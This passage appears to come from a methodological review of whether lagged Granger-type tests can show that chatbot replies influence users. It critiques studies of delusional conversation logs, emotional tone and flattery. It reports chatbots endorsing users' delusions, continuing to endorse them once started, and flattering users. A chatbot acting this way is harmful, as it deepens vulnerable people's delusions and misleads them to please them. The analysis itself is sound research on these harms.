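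Slow sampling is a more ordinary way to miss a real effect. If a reply raises the user's agitation by 0.5 the next day, and 80% of the rise survives each further day, only 0.13 remains a week after the reply. An effect that lasts a single day may not show up in a weekly survey. Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, solved this problem exactly for a simple model of brain signals. Once the interval between samples exceeds the delay with which one signal affects the other, the measured Granger causality falls exponentially as the interval grows. They also found "black spots", intervals at which a real influence is nearly undetectable, and cases where sampling less often made an influence easier to detect. Finer time steps are therefore not always better, but steps much longer than the expected delay are likely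 to miss the effect.

Errors in the chatbot's labels also hide influence by pulling the estimated coefficient towards zero, though they can't create a false effect by themselves. If error accounts for half the variation in the labels, and the replies are unrelated to the user's past, the coefficient falls by half.

### When a Granger result does identify an effect

Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, state the conditions for inferring an effect from observed time series. Suppose an experimenter can set the chatbot's reply at one moment. The intervention must be isolated, meaning that it changes nothing else before or at that moment and affects the future only through the changed reply. The recorded history must also contain enough information that, given all of that history, including the reply, the forecast for the user is the same whether the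 chatbot produced the reply or the experimenter imposed it.

In the mood example, an agitated reply is a sign that the user is agitated if the chatbot produced it, but not if it came from an experimenter.

Formally, let $\sigma_t$ indicate whether the chatbot or an experimenter determined the reply $X_t$, and let $H_t$ be the recorded history up to and including that reply. The second requirement is

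$$Y_{t+h} \perp \sigma_t \mid H_t \quad \text{for every } h \geq 1,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". If it holds, the log is enough to calculate what an intervention would do. In a linear model, the coefficient of the latest reply is then its effect on the next outcome.

White and Lu (2010), in *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems*, reached a similar condition from economics. Start with the full regression of a two-lag Granger test, but let $c_1$ and $c_2$ stand for the true effects of the last two replies, and let $u_t$ stand for everything else that moves the outcome. White and Pettenuzzo (2010), in *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, give the condition for this case as

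$$(X_{t-1}, X_{t-2}) \perp u_t \mid (Y_{t-1}, Y_{t-2}, W_t),$$

where $W_t$ contains the other recorded variables. In words, among moments with the same recorded background, the replies are unrelated to the unrecorded things that affect the user. When this holds, the replies Granger-cause the outcome if and only if they have a direct effect on it. A companion result covers replies with no direct effect, which Granger-cause the outcome if and only if the condition fails. So a positive test means that the replies have an effect or that the condition fails (or both), and the F statistic can't separate these cases.

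Both results also require that the recorded background doesn't completely determine the replies. If it did, the analyst would never see two different replies to the same background and would have nothing to compare.

A hidden common cause does not always ruin the analysis. One of Eichler and Didelez's examples fits a chatbot if its series are renamed. Long replies increase a user's sleep loss a day later, and sleep loss raises paranoia the day after that, each with a coefficient of 0.5. The true effect of the replies on paranoia after two days is therefore 0.25. Unrecorded stress also increases sleep loss after one day and raises paranoia after two. Stress affects the chatbot only through sleep, which is recorded, because a user who is awake later chats for longer.

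If the stress coefficients are both 1 and all the random terms have the same variance, a regression of paranoia on the recorded series gives sleep loss a coefficient of 1.0, twice its true value. It also gives the replies a direct coefficient of −0.25 at a lag of two days, which is a false positive because they have no direct effect. The total two-day effect along both paths is still correct, at $1.0 \times 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$. The two errors cancel because stress has no unrecorded route to the replies.

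### Would a complete record remove the problem?

Unlike most other suspected causes, a text chatbot's reply depends only on the conversation so far, any stored memory, the system prompt and other settings, and the random sampling of each word. A friend who replies to a message may also have noticed a tremor in the user's voice or heard gossip from a neighbour, but the user's mood can affect the chatbot's reply only through the text. Someone with access to the conversation, memory and settings could hold them fixed, and replies would then vary only through random sampling, which is unrelated to anyone's mood.

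*Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) makes the general version of this argument. When an algorithm decides using only inputs that the analyst can observe, its decisions are as good as random among cases with the same inputs. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) similarly assume that once we know the recorded input and which language model produced the output, the user's hidden state carries no further information about that output. They consider this natural for a single exchange with a model that keeps no memory, but warn that it generally fails over many rounds. The user's state affects the second prompt, which affects the second reply, so a record of the opening prompt is no longer enough. Storing the complete input to every reply should make the assumption hold again for each turn.

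Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, doubt that this works in practice. It requires sequential ignorability, meaning that the next message is as good as random given the conversation so far. They object that people's beliefs and conversational style shape both the conversation and the outcome. But in the causal chain they draw, those traits affect the chatbot's message only through the history, so holding the complete history fixed would break the chain. The objection still matters because analysts almost never manage to do that.

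The usual information set contains one score per message, so anything in the text that the chatbot picked up but the score left out becomes a hidden common cause. In the job-loss example, Tuesday's message contained the word "severance", but a label for tone discards it. Most logs also omit much of the context, including system prompts and memory. Even an analyst who had every word would face a problem that Fresh and Shin describe. A long conversation is practically unique, so no second user has the same history and a different reply.

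Random sampling could in principle supply the missing comparison, but a model often responds to the same context in much the same tone each time. Suppose that sampling accounts for 1% of the variation in the chatbot's tone in the mood example. An analyst who could safely use all the variation would need about 230 messages to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2, but one who could use only the random part would need about 23,000. A company could reach that number by pooling many users, but a clinician with one patient's log usually couldn't.

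Only the company could go further. If it stored the exact input to each reply, it could have the same version of the model answer again fifty times, average the tone of those answers, and use only the difference between that average and the tone of the reply it sent. That difference is random by construction. This would be much better evidence than an ordinary Granger test, but it still wouldn't isolate tone. A warmer reply may also be longer or contain different advice, and Fresh and Shin point out that even random variation in messages can't separate features that occur together.

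### What the usual checks can catch

Running the test backwards in time, which analysts in many fields do to look for hidden common causes, is not a useful check on a chatbot log. A law passed in 2020 can't have changed incomes in 2018, so if it "predicts" them, something other than the law's effect must explain the link. In a chatbot log, there is already an ordinary explanation. Tuesday's reply responds to what the user has written, so it carries information about Monday's message. In the mood example, predicting each message from the following message and the following reply gives the reply a coefficient of 0.53, the same as in the forward test. A chatbot with a strong effect on its users would usually produce a positive backward result too, because its replies depend on what they write.

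A better placebo is an outcome that the chatbot can't affect. Suppose a user is involved in a court case. If the tone of the chatbot's replies helps predict how many letters the other side's lawyer sends the next week, the progress of the case is probably affecting both, and it may also be affecting the user's distress. This check detects only common causes that also affect the placebo outcome. It would miss a private mood that has no effect on the lawyer's letters, so the best placebo shares as many causes as possible with the real outcome.

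Another option is to replace the chatbot's replies with those from a different conversation and run the test again. Yuan and Shou describe a similar check for laboratory experiments with 20 or more independent trials, in which researchers compare pairs of series from the same trial with pairs from different trials. If the conversations are matched on date and length, the swap tests whether the result comes from something they all share, such as a model update or the habit of ending on a friendly note. If the swapped replies predict the user as well as the real ones do, the original result is not evidence that the chatbot influenced the user.

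The opposite outcome, a drop in F after the swap, is less informative than it looks. Replies to another user don't mirror this user's mood, so in the mood example the swapped F would be around 1 against the real 29, and the check would seem to confirm an influence that doesn't exist. Yuan and Shou explain that replacement series of this kind test whether two series are independent, which is a different hypothesis from the absence of Granger causality. The analyst could come closer to holding the history fixed by taking each substitute reply from a conversation with nearly the same preceding text, but such matches are scarce.

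Shuffling a conversation's own replies is worse because it destroys the carry-over from one turn to the next, so almost any real series looks unusual by comparison. In Yuan and Shou's simulations of unrelated populations, a correlation test based on shuffling gave false positives in 30% to 92% of cases, instead of the expected 5%.

Finding the same result in many users doesn't rule out a common cause either. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that a hidden cause that works the same way everywhere produces false links as stable as real ones. If moods carry over and chatbots mirror them in a thousand people, the false link from the mood example will appear in all of them.

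Analysts can also try to model the hidden cause. A state-space model treats mood as an unseen series and both tone scores as noisy readings of it, then estimates whether the replies have any influence of their own. Elvira recommends moving to such models because a false link can disappear once the model includes the omitted process. Given enough data, the right model would find no influence in the mood example. But it relies on assumptions about the noise, for instance that labelling errors don't persist, which is false if a user's sarcasm is mislabelled ten times in a row.

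Flexible models don't remove the problem of hidden common causes. Meng trained a neural network to reconstruct one from noisy proxies. The network did better than the proxies in one partly simulated setting, but Meng calls its performance on fully synthetic data "terrible" and asks readers for advice. The underlying limit, as Chicharro and Panzeri (2014) explain in *Algorithms of causal inference for the analysis of effective connectivity*, is that different causal structures can produce exactly the same pattern of dependence among the recorded variables. Once we allow unrecorded variables, the number of structures that fit has no upper bound. Elvira mentions two algorithms, tsFCI and LPCMCI, that can mark a link as possibly due to a hidden common cause without trying to reconstruct that cause.

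Sensitivity analysis calculates how much measurement error it would take to explain the result. In the mood example, the analyst can assume that some share of the variation in the user's score is error, correct the regression for it, and see how far the chatbot's coefficient falls from 0.53. If the share is 25%, the coefficient is still 0.46. At 45% it is 0.21, and at 50%, the true share, it is zero. An analyst who tried corrections only up to 25% would wrongly call the finding robust. To choose the right correction, the analyst needs separate evidence on the size of the error, for example from comparing the labels with some users' own ratings of their mood as they write.

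## The test applied to delusional conversations

The study by Mehta and colleagues is the most direct use of a Granger-type test on delusional conversations. It covers 390,447 messages in logs donated by 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The paper first appeared in April 2026. In the October revision, Mehta and colleagues describe their findings as the first quantitative evidence that people and chatbots "can form feedback loops of delusion".

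### Feedback or echo

The paper compares two explanations. In the first, which Mehta and colleagues call bidirectional belief amplification, the user and chatbot reinforce each other. For example, the user hints at a secret mission, the chatbot treats it as real, the user comes back more certain, and the chatbot matches that certainty. In the second, the user supplies the delusion and the chatbot only repeats it in better prose. The user would have written the same things next even if the replies had been bland.

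In both explanations, users influence chatbots. The explanations differ only in whether the chatbot's reply changes the user's next message. A company would want to know which is right, because if the chatbot only echoes its users, making it less agreeable will make the transcripts look better without helping the users.

The model therefore splits the conversation into four pathways. Reinforcement is the chatbot's influence on the user, and mirroring is the user's influence on the chatbot. Entrenchment is the influence of users' earlier messages on their later ones, and self-consistency is the same thing for the chatbot. The feedback model includes all four pathways and the echo model omits only reinforcement, so they are the full and restricted regressions of a Granger test.

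### One delusional message, three turns

Each message counts as 1 if its label says that it endorses a delusion and 0 if not. For each pathway, the model keeps a running tally $z$ of recent delusional messages from the source, and the tally fades as the conversation goes on:

$$z_t = e^{-\lambda}(z_{t-1} + u_t).$$

Here $u_t$ is the number of new delusional messages from the source, and $\lambda$ is the decay rate. A large $\lambda$ means that earlier messages quickly lose their weight in the tally. The tally updates with each message from the predicted speaker and resets at the start of each conversation.

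Two tallies feed each prediction. With H for the human and C for the chatbot, and the source written first, the equation for the user is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_H + \beta_{CH}\,z_{CH} + \beta_{HH}\,z_{HH},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the user's next message endorses a delusion. The left side is the log-odds of that event, $\alpha_H$ is the user's starting level, and each $\beta$ is the strength of a pathway. The chatbot has an equation of the same form. Strengths and starting levels differ from person to person, and the figures below are averages across the 19.

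Mehta and colleagues call $z$ a latent state, which could be misleading because the labels and the decay rate determine every value of $z$. The tally contains no unrecorded mood or belief, so this model does not try to estimate a hidden cause as an unseen series, as some models do.

Suppose the chatbot endorses a delusion once, in an otherwise ordinary conversation. The chatbot-to-user pathway has a strength of 1.25 and a decay rate of 0.86. By the user's next message, the tally has decayed from 1 to $e^{-0.86} = 0.42$, so the reply adds $1.25 \times 0.42 = 0.53$ to the log-odds for that message. It adds 0.22 for the second message and 0.09 for the third.

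The average user's $\alpha_H$ is −2.98 in log-odds, which corresponds to a 4.8% chance that a message endorses a delusion. Adding 0.53 gives −2.45, or 7.9%. The chance then falls to 6.0% for the second message and 5.3% for the third. If the coefficients are effects, which is a large assumption, then in a quiet conversation about twenty delusional replies from the chatbot would produce one extra delusional message from the user, not counting any that message leads to.

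| Pathway | Strength β | Decay λ | Half-life, in messages | Added log-odds at first, second and third message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53, 0.22, 0.09 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 1.26, 0.28, 0.06 |
| User to same user | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.76, 0.57, 0.42 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 0.95, 0.73, 0.56 |

The half-life, $\ln 2/\lambda$, is the number of messages it takes for half of an influence to fade. The strengths are hard to compare by themselves because an influence has already partly faded by the next message, when it first has an effect. The user's influence on the chatbot has 4.5 times the strength of the chatbot's influence on the user (5.68 against 1.25), but the ratio is about 2.4 at the next message. A single delusional message from the user raises the chance that the reply endorses a delusion from 7% to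 21%.

The same addition to the log-odds raises the probability more once a conversation is delusional. After a long run in which both sides have endorsed the delusion every time, the average user's chance of sending another delusional message is about 51% based on their own past messages alone, and 72% when the chatbot's accumulated replies are included. The fitted model therefore describes a loop that can sustain itself, even though one reply in a calm conversation changes very little.

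### What the comparison found

The feedback model fits the users' messages better than the echo model by a chi-square of 2,988 on 3 degrees of freedom. The three degrees of freedom are the three numbers that the echo model lacks: the average strength of the chatbot-to-user pathway, how much that strength varies between people, and its decay rate. Useless additions would push chi-square above 7.8 only one time in twenty. (The textbook threshold isn't quite right here, because a pathway with no strength has no decay rate to estimate, but no correction for that would rescue the echo model.)

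The chi-square is this large partly because the logs are long, and the test treats messages from 19 people as largely separate pieces of evidence. The improvement per message is small. On average, across roughly 181,000 user messages, the feedback model gives the label that occurred a probability about 0.8% higher in relative terms than the echo model does, for example 90.0% instead of 89.3%. The chatbot's past does help to predict the user when the two series of labels are the only information considered.

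Mehta and colleagues compare the pathways and conclude that users exert a strong but brief influence on chatbots, and chatbots a longer-lasting one on users. The half-lives differ, but both are shorter than one message, and little of either influence is left by the third message. A single delusional message from the user adds a total of 1.6 to the chatbot's later log-odds, while one from the chatbot adds only 0.9 to the user's.

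Mehta and colleagues' measure of average influence gives the opposite order, with 0.38 log-odds for chatbot to user and 0.24 for user to chatbot. Much of the reversal arises because chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as users did, and the confidence intervals of the two averages overlap. They also found that the chatbot's influence on the user stays correlated with its own earlier values for nine messages, against four in the other direction. A single reply's influence lasts far fewer than nine messages. The correlation lasts longer because chatbots endorse delusions in runs, and each new reply in a run adds to the measured influence.

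The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest pathway on average, at 1.09 log-odds, nearly three times the next largest. It at least doubled the odds of a delusional reply in well over a third of chatbot messages and multiplied them more than sevenfold in a quarter. Users' influence on themselves was that strong in 2.8% of their messages. Mehta and colleagues describe the chatbot as a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the person starts it.

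If that is right, companies should address more than sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user, which gets most of the blame in public discussion. In the model, a chatbot that has begun to endorse a delusion tends to continue even when the user gives it no further encouragement. If it has endorsed the delusion in every reply for a long stretch and the user's own contribution has faded to nothing, the fitted values give an 81% chance that the next reply endorses it too. That chance falls to 62% after one reply that doesn't endorse the delusion, 45% after two and 32% after three, still far above the starting level of 7%. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids one.

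Researchers can test this part of the model by experiment without putting anyone at risk. They can take a real conversation, replace the chatbot's earlier delusional replies with neutral ones, keep the user's messages unchanged, and have the chatbot write the next reply many times under each version. Any difference between the two sets of replies would be the effect of the chatbot's earlier ones. *DelusionEval* (2026) already supplies most of the materials. It gives current chatbots 677 conversation histories (12,591 turns) from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and checks what the chatbots write next. They still show the behaviours found in the original logs. But replaying a conversation can't show what the user would have written after a different reply, which is what the dispute between feedback and echo is about.

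### A topic that neither model contains

The feedback model's better fit is decisive evidence that the chatbot influences its users only if nothing else could make the chatbot's past behavior useful for prediction. In the mood example, a hidden common cause made past tone scores predictive, and the same can happen just as easily with yes-or-no labels.

An invented user discusses a prophecy in 30% of exchanges and ordinary matters in the rest, and the chatbot has no influence on the user or the topic. The topic tends to persist. The prophecy comes up in 93% of exchanges that follow one about it and in 3% of those that follow an ordinary one. In exchanges about the prophecy, 46% of the user's messages and 88% of the chatbot's endorse a delusion, compared with 2% and 3% in ordinary exchanges. This gives overall rates of 15.2% for the user and 28.5% for the chatbot, almost the same as the 15.3%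 and 28.6% in the real logs.

When the user's latest message endorsed no delusion, their next message endorses one 38% of the time if the chatbot's reply did, and 4% of the time if it didn't. The reply seems to multiply the risk by nine, but it only reveals the topic. The user's messages are a poor guide to the topic because more than half of those about the prophecy don't endorse anything, while the chatbot's replies almost always reveal it.

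Including more of the user's earlier messages only partly solves the problem. After five user messages in a row without a delusion, the next is still delusional 27% of the time if it follows a delusional reply and 4% of the time otherwise. An echo model fitted to this conversation would fit worse than a feedback model, even though the echo model is the correct one. The chatbot's earlier replies would also appear to drive its later ones, since it endorses a delusion in 76% of the replies that follow a delusional reply and 9% of the others. A persistent topic can therefore produce the same pattern as the flywheel, too.

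Real conversations probably don't divide this neatly, so the example doesn't show how much of the 2,988 comes from topics. It does show that the comparison can't measure that share. Mehta and colleagues let each person have a different starting level, which accounts for stable differences between people. But someone who uses one conversation for the prophecy and another for tax returns has the same starting level in both. Neither model includes the change of topic, or events such as a week of bad sleep or a frightening letter.

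Each model also assumes that the influence of a user's past messages on their later ones fades at a single rate. If a user's delusional messages come in short bursts within a preoccupation that lasts for hours, one rate can't describe both the bursts and the preoccupation. The chatbot's recent replies may then predict the user's next messages partly because they carry information about the user's history that the entrenchment tally no longer reflects.

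A fairer test would compare the feedback model with one in which a hidden topic influences both the user and the chatbot, but the chatbot doesn't influence the user. Mehta and colleagues have released the yes-or-no labels, so other researchers can fit such a model. If the feedback model still fit clearly better, the evidence against the echo account would be much stronger than it is now. Even this would not settle every case, because the chatbot can influence the topic. For example, a reply that ends with "Shall we decode the next verse?" keeps the conversation on the prophecy. The chatbot then affects the user partly through the topic, so an analyst who controlled for the topic would remove part of the effect.

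Mehta and colleagues describe dependence over time as necessary but not sufficient for causation, and they do not claim that their comparison proves it. They warn that readers could mistake the findings for causal evidence and make worse clinical or policy decisions. They offer time order as the best substitute for an experiment that would be unethical.

This is a reasonable defence of having done the study. (Even "necessary" is a little strong if it refers to a dependence that a test can measure, since a hidden cause can cancel out a real effect.) But the paper's wording is inconsistent. The abstract says that chatbots "exert" influence on people, while the Mehta and colleagues project page correctly describes the evidence only as "consistent with feedback loops".

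### Noisy labels, a chosen sample and missing corrections

The chatbot-to-user figure is small enough for labelling errors to matter. About a third of the flagged user messages are false alarms, or roughly 5% of everything the users wrote, and the labelling model is given the chatbot's preceding reply along with each message. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 7.2% of the user messages that follow a delusional reply and on 4.1% of the others. That 3.1-point gap would equal the whole rise from 4.8% to 7.9%. Nobody has measured whether false alarms are more common after delusional replies. To find out, people could label a few hundred user messages without seeing the chatbot's side of the conversation, though they would misread some replies like "yes, exactly".

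The sample was also chosen for harm and delusion, so it will tend to contain people whom delusional replies affected, if such replies affect anybody. Suppose two people's chatbots endorse the same strange idea. If one person changes the subject and the other spends the night on the idea, only the second is likely to donate a log to a study of chatbot harm.

The estimates are consistent with this. The strength of the chatbot-to-user pathway averages 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.62 between people, so under the model's assumptions about 98% of people like these would have a positive coefficient. That share could be far lower among all heavy users. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) point out in *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, that nobody knows how many intensive users stay well, so the risk can't be estimated.

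Mehta and colleagues limit their findings to the people they studied, but add that even a very small share of chatbot users can mean hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI estimates, in a figure cited by Augustin and colleagues, that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is more than half a million people, which is a good reason to study the problem.

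The third gap is that the model codes every chatbot reply that doesn't endorse a delusion as 0. "I don't think anyone is following you" gets the same value as a recipe for soup. The coefficient therefore compares endorsement with a mixture of corrections, refusals, neutral answers and changes of subject.

Endorsement can seem to raise the risk of a delusional message when the difference comes entirely from corrections lowering it. Suppose a user writes a delusional message 8% of the time after an endorsement or a neutral reply, and 2% of the time after a correction. If half of the replies other than endorsements are corrections and half are neutral, the average risk after them is 5%, so endorsement seems to raise the risk from 5% to 8%.

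Blunt contradiction may make a person defend a delusion harder, in which case the corrections in the comparison group would raise its average and hide some of the harm of endorsement. Augustin and colleagues note that clinicians who deal with delusions in a crisis mostly ask what the person believes and how it affects them, and spend less effort disputing it. A designer can't use the fitted model to decide whether a chatbot should disagree, ask a question or change the subject. Mehta and colleagues list refusals and corrections as future work.

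### Would the delusion have come anyway?

Psychiatrists had a version of the echo explanation long before chatbots, which is that people who become psychotic build their delusions from whatever their culture provides. Moore and colleagues mention a famous 1919 description of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a review of recent cases, describes patients who felt that their smartphones were reading their thoughts. On this view, such cases don't justify concluding that phones cause psychosis, and chatbots may be only the latest material for delusions.

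Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, make this argument from history, with books, films and music as earlier examples. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, make it from the structure of delusions. They borrow a distinction between form and content from the psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers. The form is the kind of experience, such as a persecutory or messianic delusion, and the content is what it is about. The conviction that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment. A delusion about a chatbot has new content in a familiar form, and a doctor can infer little from the content about which illness the patient has.

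The argument deserves more weight than the chi-square might suggest, because the study hardly tests it. Suppose someone is becoming psychotic for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The chatbot claims that supermarket receipts contain a code, and the person writes thirty messages about receipts. Without the chatbot, the person might have written three messages about the neighbours and spent the night watching the street. The chatbot-to-user pathway would correctly reflect a real effect on what the person typed, even though the person would be no more ill than otherwise.

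Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may turn mild delusional ideas into clinically serious ones by increasing preoccupation and conviction. More delusional messages could be a sign of preoccupation, at least with the chatbot, but Mehta and colleagues state that the labels don't capture conviction.

Unlike older technology such as television, a chatbot answers its users and can adapt what it says to their theories. Augustin and colleagues suggest, as a working hypothesis, that people are shifting from having delusions about technology to constructing delusions with it. They give the example of a man who asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt from a Chinese restaurant. It reportedly found references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

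The sceptics accept some of this. Carlbring and Andersson agree that chatbots may reinforce psychotic thinking by avoiding confrontation. Nielsen and Osler worry about what they call existential drift, in which a person still feels part of a shared world while settling into an increasingly private one. They add that this drift need not involve any delusional belief, so a log could contain months of it with every label at zero.

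No one appears to have published a direct response to Mehta and colleagues by early December 2026. Nielsen and Osler wrote in May that the field had no systematic empirical research, only anecdotes, case reports and commentaries, but they overlooked the first version of Mehta and colleagues' study, released in April. The review by Augustin and colleagues is the closest to a reply. They treat Moore and colleagues' analysis of the same logs as support for an "amplification spiral", but they also state that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. They leave open whether the chatbot triggers the illness, amplifies it or merely becomes part of it.

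A researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *what to make of ai psychosis* (2026) calls the chatbot a catalyst if it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, and an amplifier if it worsens an existing illness. The researcher says the catalyst role "certainly could happen, but it's very hard to prove". The pathway model can't distinguish a catalyst from an amplifier because it includes no information about the person from before the log begins. Another review, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, considers it equally plausible that vulnerable people are drawn to intensive chatbot use, which then worsens their condition, so both feedback and prior illness would be real in such a case.

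One published case shows how hard the causes can be to separate. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, and while taking a prescribed stimulant, she began to ask GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot said that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and, as she grew more convinced, that she was not crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could talk to him. She recovered on antipsychotic medication.

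Three months later, she had stopped the medication, resumed the stimulant and lost sleep while traveling. She was using ChatGPT again, now running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The delusion about her brother still came back, largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues think this second episode supports the possibility that the chatbot's role was coincidental. They also conclude from the logs before the first episode that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in it.

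Both judgements can be right, since someone who has already had a delusion may need less help to return to it. Pierre and colleagues could weigh the two only because they knew about her sleep, the stimulant and her medication. The pathway model would have used only her messages, the chatbot's replies and a column of ones and zeros for each.

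## Tests on emotional tone and flattery within conversations

Mehta and colleagues worked with 19 people whose conversations had already gone wrong. Other researchers have run lagged tests on ordinary conversations, where they can recruit hundreds of people and choose the chatbot. Their results seem to conflict. In one study, emotional tone passes between chatbot and user equally strongly in both directions. In another, the user's tone predicts the chatbot's, but the chatbot's tone barely predicts the user's.

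### Talking compared with writing

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had 334 people each hold three conversations of about five minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4. The topics were drawn at random from a list that ranged from gratitude to hurt feelings. Another 193 people wrote journal entries on the same topics, spending about a minute on each entry. Everyone rated their current happiness from 0 to 100 after each topic.

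For nine of the twelve shared topics, people were happier after talking than after writing, and the gap was larger for more negative topics. In a regression adjusting for age, gender, education and depression, the gap was about zero for gratitude and about 18 points for hurt feelings.

Heffner and colleagues assigned topics at random, but they don't report randomly assigning people to talk or write. They recruited the two groups separately. The writers were 62% women with an average age of 37, while the talkers were 43% women with an average age of 45. The researchers also excluded 4% of the writers and 13% of the talkers, some of whom hadn't finished all three conversations. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to quit, the remaining talkers would look happier than the whole group was.

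The talkers wrote their first messages before seeing any reply, and these messages matched the journal entries in length and tone. So differences between the groups seem unlikely to explain the 18-point gap.

Participants who wrote gave their rating after one minute of recalling a deep hurt, while those who talked to the chatbot gave theirs after about five. Some of the hurt may fade in four extra minutes regardless of how people spend them, and a group that wrote for five minutes would have shown how much. The chatbot also had hidden instructions to be "empathic and therapeutic", so the result may not apply to chatbots in general.

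### Who leads whom

The comparison with journaling can't show why the talkers felt better. Heffner and colleagues' explanation is that people gradually take on the chatbot's positive tone, and they support it with a lagged model. GPT-4 scored the tone of each message from 0 to 10 without seeing the rest of the conversation, so these labels can't borrow from the preceding reply. With $U$ for the user's tone and $C$ for the chatbot's, the fitted equations are

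$$U_t = a_U + 0.21\,U_{t-1} + 0.35\,C_{t-1},$$
$$C_t = a_C + 0.18\,C_{t-1} + 0.35\,U_{t-1}.$$

Each 0.35 is a cross-lagged effect, the coefficient on one variable's earlier value in a model that predicts a second variable's later value and controls for the second variable's earlier value. Despite the name, a cross-lagged effect is not necessarily causal. With one lag, testing whether it is zero amounts to a Granger test. For the chatbot-to-user effect, the t statistic is 12.1, equivalent to an F of about 147.

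The two cross-lagged effects do not differ detectably (z = −0.2, one-sided p = .42). The usual two-sided p-value would be .84. But the two effects may not be comparable. Heffner and colleagues number the messages in pairs, and if the lag is one pair, one of the equations omits the message the speaker is answering.

A chatbot with no influence on its users could produce all four coefficients. This happens in the hidden-mood example if 61% of any departure in mood carries over to the next message, the user's score has an error variance of 0.75, and the chatbot's tone equals 0.69 times the mood plus noise with a variance of 0.31. If the chatbot's equation uses the message being answered, the regressions then give 0.21 and 0.35 for the user and 0.18 and 0.35 for the chatbot. The real users probably did respond to the chatbot's replies, but the coefficients can't show how much.

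Heffner and colleagues also split the explained variation in the user's tone between the regression's two predictors. The chatbot's share rises from 46.1% on positive topics to 68.6% on negative ones, and they conclude that chatbots have more impact when the topic is negative. But the explained variation may be a small part of the total, and the chatbot's share can rise because the other predictor gets weaker.

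The chatbot's share may rise on negative topics because the user's own past becomes a weaker predictor. The coefficient on the user's own past falls by 0.03 with each step down the ranking of topics, or by about 0.18 between the average positive topic and the average negative one. Heffner and colleagues report no matching change in the chatbot-to-user coefficient. In a simple case with uncorrelated, equally variable predictors, if the chatbot's coefficient stays at 0.35 while the user's own falls from 0.38 to 0.24, the chatbot's share rises from 46% to 68%.

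The task itself may also change the user's tone. Someone asked to describe a time of depression starts with a negative tone, which has more room to rise than to fall. Users' tone did rise on negative topics and fall slightly on positive ones, which might happen because they had finished the description they were asked for. The journal entries can't show how much of this change would happen without replies, because each writer produced only one entry per topic.

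### Flattery with real and simulated users

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots side by side, without knowing which was which. Two of the chatbots had extra training on people's preferences, which made them more flattering and more inclined to act as companions. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from that person's profile.

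Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored every message from 1 to 10 for flattery and for relationship-seeking, which means treating the other side as a social companion. The lagged analysis covers the two specially trained chatbots and conversations with at least three user messages. For real users, that left 6,784 observations from 486 people. Leaving out the terms for the person and the chatbot version, the equations are

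$$U_t = a_U + b_U U_{t-1} + c_U M_{t-1},$$
$$M_t = a_M + b_M M_{t-1} + c_M U_t,$$

where $M$ is the chatbot's score. The second equation uses $U_t$, the message that the chatbot is answering, so it avoids the pairing problem.

| | Chatbot to user | User to chatbot | User's own past | Chatbot's own past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, real users | 0.057 | 0.151 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Flattery, simulated users | 0.057 | −0.084 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
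| Relationship-seeking, real users | 0.074 | 0.139 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Relationship-seeking, simulated users | −0.016 | −0.084 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

All the coefficients between real users and chatbots are positive, and Kirk and colleagues call the flattery mutually reinforcing. But the reinforcement is weak. If the coefficients are effects, a one-point rise in the user's flattery raises the flattery in the reply by 0.151, which raises the flattery in the user's next message by 0.009, compared with 0.17 from the user's own past flattery. Real users also hardly flattered at all, and 90% of their conversations got the lowest possible score.

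The chatbot-to-user coefficient for flattery is 0.057 for both real and simulated users. The simulated users were GPT-4o continuing a conversation in character, so no person was growing attached to a chatbot. The coefficient for real users therefore doesn't have to mean that anything about them changed beyond the wording of their next message, since they may just have been polite in return.

In the other direction, flattery from real users predicts more flattery from the chatbot, while flattery from simulated users predicts less, even though the chatbots are the same. This may be because the simulated users were already full of praise by their second message, which gave the chatbot little to agree with. A company that tested for runaway flattery only on simulated users would find a feedback loop that reduces flattery and miss the self-reinforcing one that Kirk and colleagues found with people.

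Simulated users could still help check the method. A researcher can change one reply, have the simulated user answer again many times, and measure the true effect on the next message. Comparing that effect with the lagged coefficient would show how accurate the coefficient is, at least for simulated users.

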